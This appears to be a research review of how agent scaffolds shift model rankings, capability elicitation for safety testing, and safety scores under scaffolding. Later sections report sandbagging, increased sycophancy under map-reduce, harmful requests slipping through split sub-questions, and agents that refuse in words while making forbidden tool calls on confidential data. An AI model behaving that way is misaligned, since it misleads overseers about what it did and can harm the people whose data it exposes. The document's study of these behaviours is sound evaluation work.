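The ranking of the models also changed with the scaffold. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds and counted a reversal in the two models' order in six of the nine comparisons.

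Chance could also produce six reversals. Each pair of models can change order in at most two of the three comparisons between scaffolds, so the maximum for the three pairs is six. If the models were equally good and each scaffold ranked them randomly, the expected number of reversals would be 4.5, and all six would occur 47% of the time. Three of the six reversals also depend on a half-point lead, which is a difference of one task in one of the two runs.

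Ordinary noise between runs could explain the measured differences between models. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points on 500 tasks, which correspond to 1.6 to 4.0 points on 100 tasks. The average of two 100-task runs would therefore have a variance of 1.2 to 8.1 squared points, compared with a measured variance between models of 2.37.

In this experiment, however, no model's score in any scaffold changed by more than one point between the two runs. Even at the lower end of the usual range of noise, each score would stay this close only about half the time, so it is surprising that all nine did. Taken at face value, this agreement means that rerunning the same tasks would probably preserve most of the order.

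But all the runs used the same 100 tasks, so repeating the runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 5 points, as big as the largest gap between models in the table. Another sample of 100 tasks could easily put the models in a different order.

The evidence for an effect of the scaffolds is stronger, because all three models improved at each step from the minimal to the full scaffold. A standard test that treats the interaction between model and scaffold as noise gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the scaffolds and shows no significant difference between the models.

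### How well rankings survive a change of scaffold

Larger collections of results provide better evidence that model rankings change with the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs from HAL and estimated how much of the variation in results comes from models, tasks, scaffolds and their interactions. From this they calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. This was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. The estimates are imprecise because HAL has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark, and the 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

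Kapoor and colleagues noticed that on the Online Mind2Web benchmark, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Testing both families in only one of these scaffolds would have given one family an advantage.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, compared model rankings across scaffolds in the HAL data. On GAIA, the chance that two models kept their order when the scaffold changed was only 58%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the rankings largely held. They also found that, after allowing for the benchmark and the cost of a run, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. They note that most of these comparisons use HAL's generalist scaffold as the baseline, and that a different baseline could have changed the results.

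The two analyses seem to conflict on CORE-Bench Hard. Gundlach and colleagues report that model rankings tended to reverse between a specialist scaffold and Claude Code, but Hardy and colleagues found rankings more consistent on this benchmark than on any other they analysed. This is probably because the Claude Code runs used Claude models, whereas Hardy and colleagues' figure covers 34 model settings from several developers. A change of scaffold is less likely to reorder models that differ widely in capability than a few closely related ones.

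*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether a small set of tasks, chosen using agents in some scaffolds, can correctly rank agents in another scaffold. It reports that rankings remain stable when scaffolds change, with a rank correlation of up to 0.92. Each agent keeps its own scaffold throughout, so the result doesn't show whether model A would still beat model B if both moved to a new scaffold.

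Hardy and colleagues likewise found that rankings of complete agents, each a model in a particular scaffold, were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99), while reliability for the models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard's order is therefore far more trustworthy for a company choosing between finished products than for a researcher ranking the models inside them.

More tasks do little to solve the researcher's problem. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is

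reliability = M / (M + I/s)

where M is the variance of the lasting differences between models, I is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and s is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, the reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two or 0.8 with four. In the HAL data, unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by 0.1 at most. On Online Mind2Web, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

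Zhang and colleagues doubt that adding more benchmarks would help, because each has its own undisclosed scaffold and the scaffolds' effects may not cancel out. Hardy and colleagues, however, project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine HAL benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their projection relies on HAL's records of which scaffold each model used and on models that share scaffolds, so it does not apply to a collection of published scores for which every developer used its own scaffold.

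### A common scaffold or a full grid

A researcher can run all the models in one common scaffold or test each model in several. Zhang and colleagues accept both methods. Using one scaffold requires fewer runs and gives a clear ranking, but only for that scaffold. Using several shows whether the ranking changes with the scaffold.

1. Decide what the result should say. "A beats B in mini-SWE-agent", a simple scaffold that Epoch AI recommends for comparing models, requires one scaffold. "A is the better coding model" requires at least two.

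2. Choose the scaffolds before seeing any results, and don't tune them for individual models. Epoch AI warns that customised scaffolds make direct comparisons difficult and can end up fitted to the benchmark.

3. Run a few tasks and read the failures. When METR did this, it found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

4. For a grid, use at least two models and two scaffolds, which Zhang and colleagues consider the smallest valid design. The scaffolds should differ in something likely to matter, such as how they shorten the history or check the work. The tasks, environment, scoring, model settings and stopping rules should stay the same.

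5. Calculate the lead of one model over the other in each scaffold. The difference between the two leads measures the interaction.

Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 55% in one scaffold, and A scores 58% and B 61% in another. A leads by 5 points in the first scaffold and trails by 3 in the second, so the interaction is 8 points. With 500 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, each lead has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors in the two leads are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 3.1 points.

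The 8-point interaction is 2.6 standard errors, so A's advantage very probably depends on the scaffold. A's 5-point lead is also unlikely to be chance. But B's 3-point lead is only 1.4 standard errors, so the test has not shown that the ranking reverses. To establish a reversal, the researcher needs a convincing lead for A with one scaffold and for B with the other, which usually takes more tasks or more runs than finding an interaction.

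A two-by-two grid is useful for checking whether a ranking changes with the scaffold. But two scaffolds are too few to show how the models would rank across scaffolds in general. Even HAL's much larger dataset left that question largely unanswered for some benchmarks.

Grids can be cheap. Zhang and colleagues' experiment cost $216 in API fees, while HAL cost about $40,000. To save money on larger grids, Ndzomga suggests using only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and preserved the ranking of agents well. The savings could pay for testing another scaffold. The method needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and raw scores on the reduced set are not comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

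### Does a common scaffold favour some models?

The main objection to a common scaffold is that it suits some models better than others. METR's preliminary results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 suggest this, and Zhang and colleagues cite a Terminal-Bench result in which a scaffold tuned around one model produced a lower score with another. Gundlach and colleagues note that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt each to the other. A model trained this way might do worse in an unfamiliar scaffold, even if it is the best model for people who use the developer's product.

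Letting each developer choose its own scaffold would avoid this bias but favor companies with more engineers, which could tune their scaffolds further. Zhu and colleagues reply that such a test compares products instead of models, and that only a fixed setup, like their wind tunnel, isolates the part being compared.

This reply justifies only the claim that one model beats another in a stated scaffold. A fixed scaffold can favour the same model on every run, so a win in that scaffold does not show that the model is better in general. Making the common scaffold official would not remove that bias.

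Testing the models in a second scaffold with a different design is a better answer to the objection. If the ranking is the same in both and the leads are larger than the noise, the objection is much weaker. If the ranking changes, the researcher should report both results instead of averaging them. She can also test each model in its native scaffold, as a separate comparison of products.

### What to disclose

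Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a *Harness Card*, a short description of the scaffold and its environment under seven headings. The last column shows the entries for their own full scaffold.

| Heading | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, limits on steps and time | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
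| Tools | List of tools, their descriptions, format of errors | Relevant tools only, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Maximum length, how the scaffold shortens and searches the history, any lasting memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved steps |
| Scheduling | The main loop and the rules for stopping, retrying, delegating and going back | Three attempts, return to one of the last three saved states |
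| Observability | Logs and saved states, and whether others can audit failures | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | How the scaffold reads and validates output, runs tests and detects mistakes | Self-checks, full validation, detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions, protection of secrets, points where a human must approve | List of approved tools |

Testers should add to the card the exact model version, provider, reasoning effort and output limit, along with the scaffold's version or, better, its code. The card has no field for the output limit, for example, which was 4,096 tokens per response in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A limit that low could cut off a model that reasons at length.

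A completed card shows that two scores came from different scaffolds, but not how much the difference in scaffold affected the scores. Measuring that effect requires results from more than one scaffold, preferably for each task. Ndzomga recommends publishing a single file with one row for each agent and task, listing the model, scaffold, date and outcome. Other researchers can then match the tasks, calculate the interaction between model and scaffold, and check a claimed reversal in model rankings without paying for the runs again.

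## Estimating what a better scaffold would add

Testing two models with the same scaffold can show which is better, but a safety team needs to know the most that one model could do. A measured score is only a lower bound on that maximum, unless luck, a shortcut or leaked answers raised it.

Luck matters most when a tester tries many scaffolds and reports the best result. If ten scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Running the top-scoring scaffold again, preferably on new tasks, and using only the new score removes this error.

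Nobody can rule out that a better scaffold exists, so a failed task proves little about the model. Safety teams therefore usually ask what a particular kind of attacker could achieve. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this human-bounding elicitation. A red team plays the attacker and tries to get the best performance it can from the model. If the team is at least as skilled and well funded as the real attackers, its best score is roughly an upper bound on theirs. The post discusses separately the risk that inputs in normal use bring out a dangerous ability.

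### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score reflects how much of each game the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% in a scaffold called Standard and 99.9% in one called Provider Adapter (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

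In Standard, the model writes notes and chooses which ones to carry forward. Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long history so the model can keep working.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these features help. The official scaffold discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Sol relied on having it.

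ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

More reasoning did not make up for the missing context. Astra scored 34 points higher in Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in Standard at maximum effort. In Standard, the last increase in effort added only 3.4 points, so a tester who saw only those scores might have concluded that Astra was close to its limit. The better scaffold also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

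ARC Prize treats Standard as the like-for-like test because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to select what information to keep. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the context management its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both results.

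OpenAI also recommends its own settings for comparing models, because they match how people use ChatGPT and Codex. This is reasonable for someone choosing between finished products, but the settings are part of OpenAI's interface, so they can't serve as a common scaffold for other companies' models.

Mixing the two kinds of result can be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in Standard. Astra leads Sol by 55 points when both are tested in Standard. The other 37 points of the reported gap came from giving only Astra the better scaffold.

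For a team that wants to know the most Astra can do, 99.9% is the relevant result. A team that relied on Standard would have underestimated the model by at least 37 points. The difference could be larger, because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room to show improvement.

### An earlier gap on a coding benchmark

Earlier tests also found large gaps between scaffolds. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and got about 33%. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%.

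The paper calls the first kind of result "low-elicitation" and the second "high-elicitation". Its simple scaffold made one attempt at each task and had no prompts written for the benchmark. The best public scaffolds often had separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying, and many used more computation. The 29-point gap therefore reflects the combined effects of better design, more computation and knowledge of the benchmark.

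The group made a separate forecast of AI progress from each kind of result. The high-elicitation forecast is closer to what the public could achieve, but nearly every data point in it comes from a different scaffold, so some of the progress it shows comes from better scaffolds.

The elicitation gap depends on how much work has already gone into the scaffold, so testers can't add 29 points to every score. METR's general-purpose scaffolds were already good, and METR found no clear gain from switching to the developers' own scaffolds. Starace warns that the gap may not shrink as models improve.

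### Letting a model improve the scaffold

Improving a scaffold by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a scaffold whose only tool was a command line and used GPT-5.4 in three roles. One agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a second read the transcripts and diagnosed the failures, and a third edited the scaffold. The third agent had to predict which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. The system tested these predictions in the next round and reversed edits that had not worked.

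Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 71.9%. Adding only the new long-term memory to the original scaffold raised the score to 75.3%, while adding only the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. The editing agent predicted about half of the tasks that its edits fixed but only 11% of those that they broke.

The 77.0% is probably too high, because the group tuned and scored the scaffold on the same 89 tasks and reported the best round. If run-to-run noise per task is the same as on SWE-bench Verified, where the standard deviation is 1.5 points on 500 tasks, the standard deviation on 89 tasks with two attempts each would be 2.5 points. The best of ten equally good scaffolds would then score almost 4 points above their true level on average, so luck could account for about half of the 7.3-point gain.

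Lin and colleagues argue that the scaffold contains general engineering experience, and they tested it in two other settings. With three other companies' models, it raised scores by 5.1 to 10.1 points on the same 89 tasks used for tuning. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which were not used for tuning, GPT-5.4's score went from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks, though the model used 12% fewer tokens. The evidence that the improvements carry over to other models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they carry over to other tasks.

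*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested the method on held-out tasks. It divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. On the final 34, three models averaged 63.2% both before and after tuning the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

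This result removes much of the support for the original claim, but the method might still produce general improvements. Wang and colleagues ran only five rounds and switched off the component that looks for ideas in public coding agents. The final test was also small. Under the same assumption about noise, the average change for the three models has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the test could easily have missed a true gain of 5 points.

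They also compared automated tuning with repeated attempts. When each model made five attempts at a task and picked the one it judged best, the average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Tuning the scaffold without access to the tests produced 67.4%. When the benchmark's own tests could pick a successful attempt, five attempts gave 82.0%. A tester looking for a model's maximum performance should therefore try repeated attempts before redesigning the scaffold. The 82.0% figure applies if the attacker could tell a success from a failure, and the 72.3% figure applies otherwise.

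Tuning worked much better on ARC-AGI-3, where the agent could write its own tools, instructions and notes while playing each game. On the 25 public games, with the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 43.3% with a fixed scaffold to 77.5%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1% to 38.2%. Terra scored only 4.6% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so even a developer's native scaffold may be far from the best available.

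These changes were specific to each game, which would be a serious objection to a claim that the scaffold is better in general. This matters less in a safety test, because someone attacking a particular network can also adapt the scaffold to that network, if they get similar feedback as they go.

### An elicitation procedure

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in 2025, summarises a checklist that the institute wrote because methods were inconsistent and results hard to compare. Its advice on experimental design, together with METR's older guidelines, leads to a procedure like this:

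1. Choose the attacker and the baseline. AISI notes that attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. The tester should decide whose abilities she is trying to match, choose a starting scaffold and a method of analysis, and run a small pilot.

2. Divide the tasks. She tunes the scaffold on one set and keeps the other for the final score. Closely related tasks, such as bugs from the same code repository, belong in the same set, because otherwise the tuning can leak information about the final test.

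3. Read the transcripts of failed runs. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends AI tools for this work, since reading everything by hand can take too long and spot checks can miss rare behaviour such as cheating. Successful runs need checking too, because a shortcut would make the score too high.

4. Separate the scaffold's failures from the model's. If an agent lost an important fact when the scaffold shortened the history, the tester can restore the fact and restart the run from that point. If the agent then succeeds, the scaffold was at fault. If it had every necessary fact in view and still drew the wrong conclusion, the model is the more likely cause, although more reasoning or another attempt might help.

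5. Fix the most common failures and run the tuning tasks again. AISI's checklist covers prompts, tools and the repair of glaring failures. A change can also do harm: without test results to guide the edits, Wang and colleagues' automated tuning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

6. Stop when the gains flatten. A reasonable rule is to stop after two successive rounds without a gain larger than the noise. With 100 tuning tasks and three runs of each version, the standard error of a difference is about 2.7 points, so gains of less than 5 points are hard to detect. Before stopping, the tester should try at least one scaffold with a different design, since Astra's scores also seemed to be levelling off in Standard.

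7. Run the final tasks and report the effort. Useful details include the working time, the cost, the number of scaffolds tried and the tuning score after each round. Starace gives METR's work on time horizons as an example: METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. AISI's researchers also record changes that did not help, which saves colleagues from repeating them.

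During the final test, the tester may still correct failures that METR (2024) calls "spurious" rather than "real". For example, if a tool crashes for a reason unrelated to the model, she can repair it and run the task again. She should make a good-faith effort to fix real failures on the tuning tasks, then accept any that remain in the final test. Correcting those would mean tuning on the final tasks as well.

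### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

For some developers, elicitation is also a formal commitment. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. The Commission says developers can rely on this chapter to comply with the corresponding obligations in the EU's AI Act.

Companies that sign the code commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" in their full risk assessments. Their methods must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below its ability). The code lists scaffolding, tools, computation at test time, rate limits, prompts and fine-tuning (additional training of the weights) as things a developer can adapt.

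It also sets two minimum standards for elicitation, which must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and must match how people are expected to use the model, with equivalent scaffolds or tools. To meet the second standard, a developer has to consider its own planned products and known products built on similar models. A test of Astra that discarded its reasoning between turns would be hard to defend under this standard, because OpenAI's products retain that reasoning.

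The code asks developers to give testers enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and to provide engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower the score. It says testers should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and testing methods. It does not prescribe a scaffold or a number of attempts, so whether a test was good enough remains a matter of judgement.

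Outsiders can judge only what developers publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with this part of the code. It records measures such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in tests related to chemical and biological weapons.

### Adding a safety margin

Even careful elicitation leaves a gap of unknown size. The code addresses a similar problem when a developer claims a new model is as safe as an earlier one. The developer must allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but this provision doesn't specify how wide.

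A simple way to set a margin is to calculate a cautious upper estimate:

upper estimate = score + 1.96 × standard error + assumed elicitation gap

If the result reaches the danger threshold, the team treats the model as having crossed it. The standard error accounts for random variation, and the assumed gap accounts for what a better scaffold might add.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson and colleagues (2023), was an influential early attempt to measure such gains. They expressed the benefit of a technique applied after the main training, such as better prompts or tools, as the increase in training computation that would have improved performance by the same amount. AISI cites research that puts gains from elicitation at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training computation. To use this range, a tester must convert it into points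 on her own benchmark.

Suppose a safety team considers a model dangerous if it can solve 60% of a set of cyber tasks. The model they test solves 45% of 200 tasks, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 51.9%. Suppose also that ten times more training computation would raise scores on this test by 10 points. A fivefold increase would then add 10 × log₁₀(5), or 7 points, and a twentyfold increase would add 13.

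| Assumed gap | Basis | Upper estimate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | No better scaffold exists | 51.9% | Below the threshold |
| 7 points | 5 times more training computation | 58.9% | Below the threshold |
| 13 points | 20 times more training computation | 64.9% | Treat as dangerous |
| 29 points | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Treat as dangerous |

The conclusion changes at a gap of 8.1 points, which is within the range AISI cites. The team needs good evidence that the gap is below 8 points, but it doesn't need to know the exact size. If its last three rounds of tuning added 6, 5 and 4 points, it doesn't have that evidence. If several rounds with different designs added almost nothing, the evidence is much stronger, though the team might still have missed a better design.

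The assumed gap should cover only the improvement that remains after elicitation. A team that has already given the model good tools and repeated attempts would count those gains twice if it added the full historical gap. A gap in percentage points also may not apply to a model with a very different starting score. The change from 33% to 62.2% multiplied the odds of success by 3.3. For a model that scores 5%, adding 29 points gives 34%, while multiplying the odds by 3.3 gives only 15%.

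A very wide margin can keep the test from separating models that need strong safeguards from those that don't. With a 29-point allowance, the team in the example would have to treat every model that scores above about 25% as dangerous. More work on elicitation can justify a narrower margin, as long as the team retests when better scaffolds appear.

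## Testing safety in the configuration that will be used

Most published safety scores come from sending questions to a bare model through an API and marking the replies. A company that releases an assistant with its own prompts, tools and safeguards can't rely on those scores.

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on a model that reliably refuses, in chat, to reveal another customer's details. Inside the agent, the scaffold may rewrite a suspicious request as a neutral instruction such as "retrieve the account history". If several sub-agents share the work, each may see only a harmless fragment of the request. The agent also has tools, so it can open the records without writing anything that a refusal test would catch. The bank may also have added filters, or left out some that the developer's product has. Some changes make an agent safer, such as a second call to the model that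 reviews each answer before the customer sees it.

### Six models in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much a scaffold changes the safety scores of six models, each from a different developer: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, but added one of the benchmarks and one of the models later. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The excluded answers included 2,000 from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

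The models took four benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. Each question is about people in a short passage, and when the passage doesn't contain the answer, the right choice is "unknown".
- TruthfulQA (817 questions) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy benchmark (500 questions) describes a user with a strong opinion and tests whether the model simply agrees.
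- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 prompts in total) mix 125 harmful requests, which the model should refuse, with 375 harmless ones that it should answer.

Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold had a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a critic (the same model with a different prompt) checked the first answer for bias, sycophancy, danger and errors, and the first agent could then revise the answer once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls, and combined the answers in a final call.

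Over the four benchmarks, models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as negligible, and ReAct and the critic stayed within that margin even after allowing for chance. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer per 14 questions. "Unsafe" is a loose term here because it includes wrong answers on TruthfulQA.

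The benchmarks are also only proxies for the dangers that worry safety teams most. Gringras did not test whether the models would help with weapons or cyberattacks, or whether they would deceive users. The scaffolds were simple, and agents called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs, so the small effect of ReAct may not hold for an agent with web access. Gringras also built the test software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, so the software may suit that model better than the others. The main finding doesn't depend on Opus, since the loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points without it.

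### What splitting a question removes

Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA, from 83.5% to 64.2%, and lowered BBQ scores by a little over 8 points. Both benchmarks are multiple-choice. To see what happened to the questions, Gringras recorded 723 of the map-reduce calls. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 original questions but in only 8 of the 423 prompts for sub-questions. The final call received the full question again, along with the answers to the sub-questions.

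A BBQ passage might describe a young man and an old man in a phone shop without mentioning which one needs help. The sub-question could be "Which of the two is more likely to struggle with a phone?" A model that isn't shown the option "unknown" may answer with the stereotype, and the final call has to choose an option based on that answer.

Gringras tested this explanation by adding the options, and an instruction to consider them, to every sub-question. Five models answered 200 questions each. Of the 1,000 answers, 854 were safe when the models answered directly, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored, so the change recovered about 60% of the loss. The recovery was 91% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Llama 4. The missing options probably account for much of the damage, but the extra instruction could have helped too.

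A scaffold's name doesn't show whether it has this fault. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points. Another map-reduce scaffold, built with LangChain, passed the original question to every sub-agent and lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

### Question format and scoring

Even without a scaffold, the format of a question affects safety scores. Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options:

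| Benchmark | With options | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

(Gringras calculated the differences from unrounded scores.)

The switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions doesn't fully explain the map-reduce losses, because open-ended questions raised scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ, while map-reduce lowered them. The losses may come from the mismatch between open-ended sub-questions and a final choice among fixed options, but Gringras didn't test that step separately.

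The two formats also had different scorers. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could produce part of the gap, and no person checked a blinded sample of its decisions. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a difference between two test procedures rather than a change in the models' underlying safety.

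The test procedure can still decide which model looks safer. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the sycophancy questions when they came with answer options (57.1% to 42.1%), but lower when they were open-ended (60.0% to 75.0%). A company whose customers type their own questions should give more weight to the open-ended results, once people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions.

A poor scoring method can even produce a false effect. When Gringras searched for refusals with keywords instead of using a model as the judge, four of five exploratory findings changed substantially. For example, the keyword method flagged 39.3% of the map-reduce scaffold's sub-answers as leaking harmful information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. In another test, a program read the "I" in sentences like "I can determine that" as the letter of an answer option. Fixing this error reduced the gap between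 two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15.

### How a small average hides large effects

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, yet some of the models changed a great deal:

| Model | Did not simply agree, asked directly | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
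| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |

(Gringras left out Gemini because the answers came from the wrong model.)

A company using Opus would find its agent much more sycophantic than the bare model, while one using Llama would find the opposite. A possible reason is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Models agreed with the user 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions included these details and 60.3% of the time when they didn't. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions included them, compared with a quarter of Llama's. This is only a correlation, and Gringras looked for it after the experiment.

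Effects can cancel out within a single model too. Llama's total over the four benchmarks rose by 0.9 points with map-reduce, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. With the critic scaffold, the models' total was within a point of their direct score, although their accuracy on BBQ questions with a clear answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Better results on TruthfulQA and sycophancy made up for most of that loss.

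The drop in BBQ accuracy seems to come from telling a model to look for bias. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and made the instructions more insistent. The strongest wording lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points compared with no review, and models chose "unknown" more often even when the passage contained the answer. A one-line change to a review prompt may therefore affect results more than adding an agent.

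A scaffold can explain little of the variation in outcomes and still matter for safety. Gringras calculated that the scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation and the benchmark 15.1%. These are shares of the variation among single answers, each of which is either safe or unsafe. With an average safety rate of about 74%, that variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The four configurations' averages (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009, which is less than half a percent of 0.19, even though the gap between the highest and lowest amounts to one additional unsafe answer in every 14 questions. The benchmark's share is large mostly because direct scores range from 34% on sycophancy to 91% on BBQ, and a company can't reduce its risk by choosing an easier test.

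Some buyers want a single safety score for each model. Gringras estimated how reliably an average over these benchmarks and scaffolds would distinguish the models if someone repeated the work with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which is so wide partly because the calculation uses only five models. This estimate doesn't prove that a combined score is worthless, but it gives a company no good reason to base a release decision on one.

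### From words to actions

Multiple-choice questions can't show what an agent will do with its tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a harmful answer in chat does damage only if the user acts on it, whereas an agent can cause the damage itself.

AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, gave models openly malicious tasks and tools for carrying them out. Leading models were "surprisingly compliant", according to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026). The paper also describes an early browser agent based on GPT-4o that pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, even though the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the wording may have contributed to the difference.

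Cartagena and Teixeira ran a newer test on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The agents had simulated tools in six fields, such as medicine, finance and law, and received requests designed to get them to open confidential records. For each run, the researchers recorded separately whether the agent refused in its final message and whether it had tried to make a forbidden tool call. One agent replied that it had to follow data-protection rules but had also called the tools for querying and exporting the protected data.

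Every model had runs in which it refused in words but still made the forbidden tool call. With a system prompt that told agents to check whether each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of at most about 4,500 runs with harmful requests. The test scored only the message after the last tool call, so some of these agents may have opened the records first and then declined to pass them on. In most of the fields, any use of a data tool counted as forbidden. This rule is fair for a bank that prohibits its agent from even opening a customer's file, but it would be too strict for tools that check permissions themselves.

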